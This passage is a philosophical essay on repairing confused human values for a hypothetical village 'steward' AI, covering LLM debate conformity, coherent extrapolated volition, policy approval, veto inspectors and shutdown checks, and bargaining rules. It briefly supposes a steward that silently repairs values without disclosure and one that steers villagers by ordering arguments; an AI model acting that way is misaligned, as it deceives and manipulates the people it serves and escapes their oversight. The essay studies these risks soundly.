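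Some proposals for idealization would have many simulated people argue until they agreed, and researchers can rerun a discussion between language models as often as they like. In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates* (2025), Sachdeva and van Nuenen had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate who was to blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The models answered simultaneously in each round in one format and took turns in the other.

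When the models answered simultaneously, GPT revised its verdicts only 0.6 to 3.1 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 41 percent for Claude and Gemini. When they took turns, however, GPT conformed strongly to the previous speakers, as did Gemini, while Claude conformed much less.

These models are old, and newer ones may be more consistent. Changing a verdict after hearing a good argument isn't a fault. But anyone who simulates a village debate has to choose a format, such as whether the villagers speak in turn, and the format is not a reason to change a verdict. If the villagers' extrapolated wishes depend on the format, whoever chooses it has some control over what the village "really" wants.

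### Convergence, vagueness and stopgaps

Defenders of idealization can hope that any reasonable procedure, run for long enough, will reach the same result despite these effects. This is quite likely for many questions. For example, it is hard to think of a reasonable course of reflection that would leave the villagers wanting old people to go cold. But agreement between procedures is good evidence only if the procedures are really different. If the villagers hear the same irresistible preacher in every procedure, they will agree because the preacher persuaded them.

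How much people should rely on idealization depends on how unsure they are to begin with. Some people argue that relying on it is safe, because a person gains by following reflection if it converges and loses nothing if it doesn't, since all the outcomes are then equally good. This works for a villager who has no idea what to care about now, but it works badly for a widow who is sure that she wants to go on visiting her husband's grave on Sundays. If one reflection procedure led her to stop and another wouldn't have, she would have given up something she loves only because of which procedure was used.

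Another defense is that a little vagueness is harmless. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but there are bald men. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* applies this to ideal advisers. If some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, we can conclude that neither life is better for her. Idealization could still rule out everything that all the versions reject.

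That seems right, and the result is worthwhile. But people can usually leave borderline cases of baldness undecided, whereas the steward has to spend sixty coins by the end of the year. If the well-informed versions split between shrines and elder care, the procedure can't settle the choice, and someone has to make it on other grounds.

A more modest defense treats idealization as a stopgap until people understand morality better. Similarly, before anyone had a good account of mathematical proof, "whatever an ideal mathematician would believe" might have been a tolerable standard for arithmetic until later generations could replace it with something more direct. The circles and regresses are less serious on this view because nobody claims that the procedure defines what is good, but they remain, since even a stopgap has to specify some procedure.

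The stopgap works best over a few small steps. A villager who has slept, eaten and heard the facts is a better judge than she was on the night the steward told her about the ghosts, and almost everyone, including her, would agree. That rested villager can then choose the next improvement, perhaps a month of talking with people who disagree with her, so each small step is approved by someone she already trusts. After a few steps the obvious improvements run out, and she has to choose between, say, a year of philosophy and a year of mourning. Her choice will affect what she ends up valuing.

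### Doubts about a hidden volition

Leibo and colleagues, in *Societal and technological progress*, reject the hope of convergence. They trace much thinking about alignment to a premise they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, which holds that under ideal conditions rational people would eventually agree on a single ethics through discussion. They consider this premise optional and doubtful, and their alternative treats lasting disagreement as normal. AI systems should fit the context they work in, communities should be able to customize them, the rules should keep changing as people learn, and several centers should share authority. On this view, a steward that simulated fifty years of village life to discover what everyone truly wants would be looking for something that doesn't exist.

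This criticism of coherent extrapolated volition partly fails, because Yudkowsky's AI is supposed to act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree and to leave the rest open. People also sometimes have wants they are unaware of. Railton's dehydrated traveler, for example, needed water before he or anyone else realized it.

However, Leibo and colleagues are probably right about the ghosts. Before the villager heard either argument, nothing in her settled whether she would follow her promise or her pity. A steward could truthfully tell her that she would build the shrine if she heard one argument first and help her aunt if she heard the other first, but neither result is what she secretly wanted all along.

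One problem with their alternative is that a steward who follows what the community currently considers appropriate will also enforce the custom that widows stay unmarried, because the custom is still in force and most villagers are used to it. Idealization is useful here even without a hidden volition. The villagers can ask whether anyone who knew that dead husbands aren't jealous would still impose that rule on a widow, and they don't need a unique ideal observer to see that the original reason for it no longer holds.

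## Dividing the decision among the three

The remarriage ban shows that idealized reflection can rule out a bad repair even when it can't pick a good one. The village could use it only for that and leave the rest of the decision to the steward or to a meeting of all the adults. Different parties can also propose a repair, choose it and reopen it, just as in a criminal case a prosecutor chooses the charges, a jury gives the verdict, and an appeal court can reopen the case.

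The best division depends on the decision, and the villagers have two different decisions to make. Every year they have to spend the sixty coins that used to go to the shrines, and they can spend them differently the year after. They are also thinking of clearing the burial grounds, which take up the only hill above the flood line, so that families in the lower houses can build there. Once they dig up the bones and put them in a common pit, nobody can restore the graves.

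### Reporting an error

Wentworth suggests that a translation method should report an error when it finds no match. This would spare people most decisions. Suppose the village's instructions use 1,000 concepts, of which 20 refer to nothing. The steward's method reports an error for 18 of these and for 20 sound concepts that it fails to match. The villagers then have 38 cases to discuss instead of 1,000, and the steward continues to look after wells, goats and feverish children as before.

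The method's designers make the routine choices because they set the standard for a match. An error shows only that a choice remains, so someone else still has to propose repairs and choose among them.

The main weakness is the two concepts the standard misses. They are probably ones with a convenient lookalike, such as the tended shrine that stood in for the contented ancestors under de Blanc's rule. The steward would repair these values without telling anyone, so nobody would know there was a choice to reopen. A stricter standard would catch more such concepts but also send more sound ones to the village meeting. It would help if the steward published its matches so that any villager could challenge one.

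Some concepts match more than one thing. In an Arbital example, people who valued warmth had always counted both the heat of a fireplace and the heat of chili peppers as warmth. When they learn that the two are physically different, it isn't obvious which one the old value should apply to. "Honoring the ancestors" might split in the same way into tending graves and doing what one's parents hoped for. The budget can pay for both, but they conflict on the hill, because most parents would have hoped that their grandchildren wouldn't drown. A translation method should therefore report when a concept matches several things, as well as when it matches nothing.

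### Judging what the AI does

Even a perfect match between concepts doesn't give people a reason to trust the AI's predictions. In *Policy Alignment* (2018), Demski proposed that an AI should do what people would want it to do according to their own beliefs, an idea Demski first called *policy approval*. The AI picks the action a with the highest value of

Σₛ P(s given that the AI does a after observing e) × U(s)

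Here s ranges over the possible states of the world, e is what the AI has observed, and P and U are the person's own probabilities and values. A more common design keeps the person's values but uses the AI's probabilities. Demski's AI needs to predict how the villagers would judge its conduct, but its concept of ghosts doesn't have to match theirs.

Suppose an old woman thinks there is a 0.9 chance that her ancestors are listening. Clearing the burial grounds is worth −100 to her if they are and +10 if they aren't, so by her beliefs its expected value is 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89. The steward puts the chance at one in a thousand, so by its beliefs clearing the grounds is worth about +9.9 to her. A steward of the usual design would clear the grounds, while Demski's would leave them alone.

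Correcting the old woman's beliefs while keeping her values would require separating the two, but Demski argues that a person's choices don't show where beliefs end and values begin. Someone who ignores all evidence that love isn't real may think this very unlikely, or may not care what happens if it is true. The old woman's neighbor might think there is an even chance that the ancestors are listening, and value clearing the grounds at −180 if they are and +2 if they aren't. His total is also −89, and for each possibility, his probability times his value is the same as hers. But if the steward corrected their beliefs, clearing the grounds would be worth 10 to her and only 2 to him.

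Under this arrangement, the AI proposes repairs and people choose among them using their present judgment. People can reopen a decision by changing their minds, as long as the AI hasn't done anything permanent. The weakness is that people would still choose based on the confused belief, so the steward would keep paying for shrines as long as the villagers believed in ghosts. Demski replies that people can learn, and that an AI may use a better source of predictions if people trust it more than themselves.

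A reader objected that an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket even if it can't explain how it knows. Demski answered that people who have no reason to think the AI reliable about lotteries have no reason to want it to buy one. This answer is persuasive for the graves, where a mistake would be permanent, but less so for a lottery ticket, which costs almost nothing. The same reader objected, more seriously, that if the AI explains its plan until people approve, it has changed the standard they were supposed to judge the plan by.

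Another reader in the discussion under *Policy Alignment* preferred a compromise in which the AI uses its own beliefs but asks for clarification when its choice is too far from what people would approve of. This would work well alongside error reporting. A steward that had mistaken masonry for devotion would get no error from its translation method, but it could still predict that spending everything on mortar would baffle the villagers.

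### An inspector who can only say stop

Coherent extrapolated volition gives the choice to idealized reflection but leaves open whether anyone should check the result. Arbital illustrates the dilemma by imagining that the ancient Greeks had built an AI to carry out their extrapolated volition. If they had checked the result first, they might have been horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle and overridden it. But if they had refused on principle to look, a design mistake might have turned the world into paperclips.

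Yudkowsky suggests a possible compromise in which a single inspector looks at the result and answers only "proceed" or "stop". If the answer is "stop", the programmers learn nothing else, so they can't use the inspector's reactions to adjust the result to their own taste. To make sure of this, the inspector might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is "stop".

Here the extrapolation proposes and chooses an outcome, the inspector can refuse it, and people can reopen the choice afterwards only if the extrapolation allows it. The weak point is that the inspector may refuse an outcome because of their own values. A Greek inspector might have rejected a peaceful world, and a devout villager might reject any future without shrines.

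More inspectors would help only if they made different mistakes. Suppose each inspector passes a fifth of the bad results and rejects a fifth of the good ones. If two inspectors must both approve a result and their mistakes are independent, they pass only 4 percent of the bad results, though they also reject 36 percent of the good ones. But two ancient Greeks would probably recoil from the same things, so the second would add little.

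*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* argues that a final check doesn't make it less urgent to work out what the AI should aim at. The arithmetic supports this. For an inspector whose error rates stay the same, fewer than 3 percent of the results she passes are bad when nine in ten of those that reach her are good, but 69 percent are bad when only one in ten is good.

Arbital also describes a check by extrapolated people, in case most of humanity, even after reflection, would happily keep artificial people as slaves. The AI would extrapolate everyone's wishes, then separately extrapolate those of the project's contributors. It would use the contributors' extrapolated wishes to accept or reject the general result, but not to edit it. If the result was rejected, the AI would repeat the general extrapolation without the parts of people that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they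 had the power to. If the new result was also rejected, the AI would shut down safely. The contributors would hold a veto that nobody voted to give them, though a veto is less tempting to abuse than the power to rewrite the result.

A veto suits the burial grounds much better than the budget. If an inspector wrongly stops the digging, the graves stay where they are and the village can reconsider, whereas wrongly stopping the budget leaves sixty coins unspent all winter.

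### Advisers one may decline to follow

People can also consult their idealized selves without letting those selves decide for them. A villager might ask the steward what she would want after ten years of study, and what she would want after a winter spent nursing her aunt. Both forecasts may be true, but she still has to decide what to do about them. If one of these later selves had turned cruel, she could treat the forecast as a warning rather than conclude that she had wanted cruelty all along.

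This removes much of the difficulty of finding the one correct idealization procedure, because two advisers can disagree and both be useful, as friends can. It also gives her a sensible way to treat advisers who are very unlike her. A version of her that has merely slept and read more can explain its reasons, and she will usually do well to listen. A version with a mind far larger than any human brain might tell her that building houses on the hill would be a terrible mistake, for reasons she could never follow. It might be right, but she can't tell whether it has noticed something valuable or gone wrong, so she can reasonably build the houses.

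The villager can still make the decision and reopen it later, but the steward gains considerable influence over what she considers. The order in which people hear arguments can change what they conclude, so the steward could probably find a future self who would recommend almost any repair. The villager should therefore choose which courses of reflection the steward forecasts, and let people who disagree with her add others. She also relies on the same confused values that made her ask for advice when she rejects it, and nothing stops her from ignoring whatever she dislikes.

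One villager's right to decline doesn't determine what her neighbors should do about the burial grounds, but the villagers' advisers can still warn them. If the villagers' later selves disagree about shrines, festivals and elder care but nearly all regret the common pit, the village has a good reason not to dig it.

### A fixed floor and a choice above it

*Position* would put some requirements beyond anyone's choice. Under its *floor*, the AI's objective is competence, which it may pursue only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. If it can't meet all these requirements, it declines the task. Above the floor, the AI adapts to local customs, such as language and holidays. It also adapts to differences in values if no external benchmark shows that one side is right and neither side requires it to violate the floor.

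Developers would propose and choose the floor, and people would choose what goes above it. Under the paper's proposal, developers would publish each version of the floor with their reasons, and affected communities, researchers and regulators could challenge it. This would give them a way to have the floor reconsidered, though a weaker one than the right to change it.

The floor would rule out repairs that depend on a lie. The steward couldn't keep the shrines funded by reporting that the ancestors were pleased. *Position* also distinguishes laws that require an AI to omit something from those that require it to say something false. The steward could obey a village law against talking of ghosts at the festival and disclose the restriction, but it would have to refuse a law requiring it to announce that the dead were listening.

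The floor gives less help in choosing among honest repairs. The paper would measure competence by outcomes, and the user's goal determines which outcomes count. The villagers' goal was the contentment of their ancestors, so the steward has nothing to measure until somebody repairs that goal. When people contest a goal, the paper leaves the choice to people above the floor, and nearly all value repair involves such a choice.

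The floor also probably doesn't exclude everything its supporters want it to. One of the paper's main examples is violent punishment, which it reports about 80 percent of children aged 2 to 14 experience in a given month. But hitting children at home is, according to the paper, lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions, so a lawfulness requirement alone wouldn't stop an AI from helping with it there. Evidence that it harms children might stop the AI, if harm counts as a failure of competence. The ban on widows remarrying is harder to exclude. Once the villagers restate it as respect for the dead, it doesn't depend on a false claim about ghosts, and it may well be the law.

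The paper considers the objection that its floor is a product of Western culture. It grants that its defense comes from a particular tradition, but replies that accuracy can be checked against reality and competence against results, whereas opinions about gender roles can't be tested this way. The distinction is fair, but devout villagers may still feel, rightly, that the steward's accuracy took their ancestors away.

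### Who should choose what

Suppose a repair gains G if people go on endorsing it and loses L if they come to regret it. The village does better to act than to leave things alone when the chance of lasting endorsement is above L / (G + L). That threshold is 0.5 for a new budget that could gain or lose 10, and 0.9 for clearing the hill, which could gain 30 or lose 270. A vote share isn't the probability of lasting endorsement, but a narrow majority is poor evidence that people will still approve in thirty years. The village can also clear the hill later, so waiting may be better even above the threshold, unless a dangerous flood is likely soon.

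One reasonable division of the powers would be:

| | Next year's shrine budget | Clearing the burial grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | The steward or any household | The steward, any household, and relatives who have moved away |
| Who chooses | A majority of the adults | Nine in ten adults, in two votes held two years apart |
| Who can stop it | Nobody, because people need the money this winter | An inspector from another village |
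| Who can reopen it | Any adult, at next year's meeting | Any adult, but only until the digging starts |

Nobody can reopen the decision afterwards, so the villagers vote twice. Between the votes, they can grieve, argue and change their minds while the graves are still there. The inspector comes from elsewhere because an outsider is less likely to share the villagers' mistakes, and has the power only to stop a repair so that an outsider can't impose one on them.

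The number of people affected matters as well as how permanent the decision is. A bad budget mostly affects people who can vote on the next one. Clearing the hill would also affect children, future villagers and relatives elsewhere, and many of the dead asked for their places on it. Arbital's article proposes extrapolating only people now alive, partly because they are an obvious group to agree on. It adds that the dead won't complain, though the villagers may need time to accept that argument. But if most living people would, after reflection, want the wishes of the dead to count, the AI can take those wishes into account.

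The more other practices depend on a concept, the less sensible it is to let one person, or one AI developer, choose its replacement for everybody. The village can change its budget without deciding what an ancestor is. But if people swear oaths on the graves and trace their rights to fields through them, clearing the hill would put every oath and boundary in doubt. The steward is well placed to list these connections, and the villagers should repair the important ones before anyone digs.

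The villagers should divide the powers before the steward forecasts anyone's wishes. In another Arbital example, two scientists disagree about the mass of the electron but can agree on how to measure it. They will agree on a method more easily before they see the result. A family that already knows the vote will go against its shrine has a reason to object to voting.

### Different repairs side by side

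The villagers don't always need a single repair. Arbital describes a person who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could keep poison off the pizza and let the person pick the topping. The steward could similarly give each household a share of part of the shrine money. One family might keep up its shrine, another might buy blankets for an aunt, and a third might save for a feast.

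This leaves fewer people with a repair they opposed and makes choices easier to reopen. A family that regrets giving up the rites can learn them again from neighbors who kept them. After ten years, the villagers could compare how the different repairs had worked out, which would be more reliable than any forecast of what they would conclude on reflection.

When people rely on a shared meaning, repairing it separately causes trouble. Suppose two families swear by the ancestors to share a well. If one family treats the oath as a binding promise and the other treats it as a polite custom, they need a common rule before the next drought. A family also may not impose its repair on someone else, as it would by restating a ban on remarriage.

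The hill is harder to share. If the builders could work around the graves that stayed, each family could decide about its own, and different repairs could coexist there too. But suppose the houses need the whole hill and twenty families have graves on it. Even if each family independently had a 90 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all twenty would agree is only about 12 percent. If any refused, the village would have to override them or give up the plan.

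Bargaining might help, since some families care far more about the hill than others do. Arbital mentions a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which each party has limited influence and can use much of it on one issue. Families with graves could give up their say over the festival in return for more say over the hill.

The outcome depends on what happens if the bargaining fails. In Bostrom's original version, a randomly chosen party then decides everything alone. According to a note added to the article in 2023, Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this gives great power to anyone who truly wants to harm the rest. Suppose each of a hundred villagers has a 1 percent chance of deciding alone, and one of them is spiteful. To each of the other 99, a decision by the spiteful man is worth −100, and a decision by anyone else is worth 1. The lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 to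 each of them. If losing the entire fund would leave them with 0, they would do slightly better to give it to him in return for a promise to leave them alone.

A safer rule is that the graves stay where they are if the villagers can't agree. Nobody can then win concessions by threatening to dig. But the rule favors the families who want the hill left alone, and the families in the lower houses bear the risk of the next flood. If the graves stay, the village should probably spend some of the sixty coins on a flood bank.
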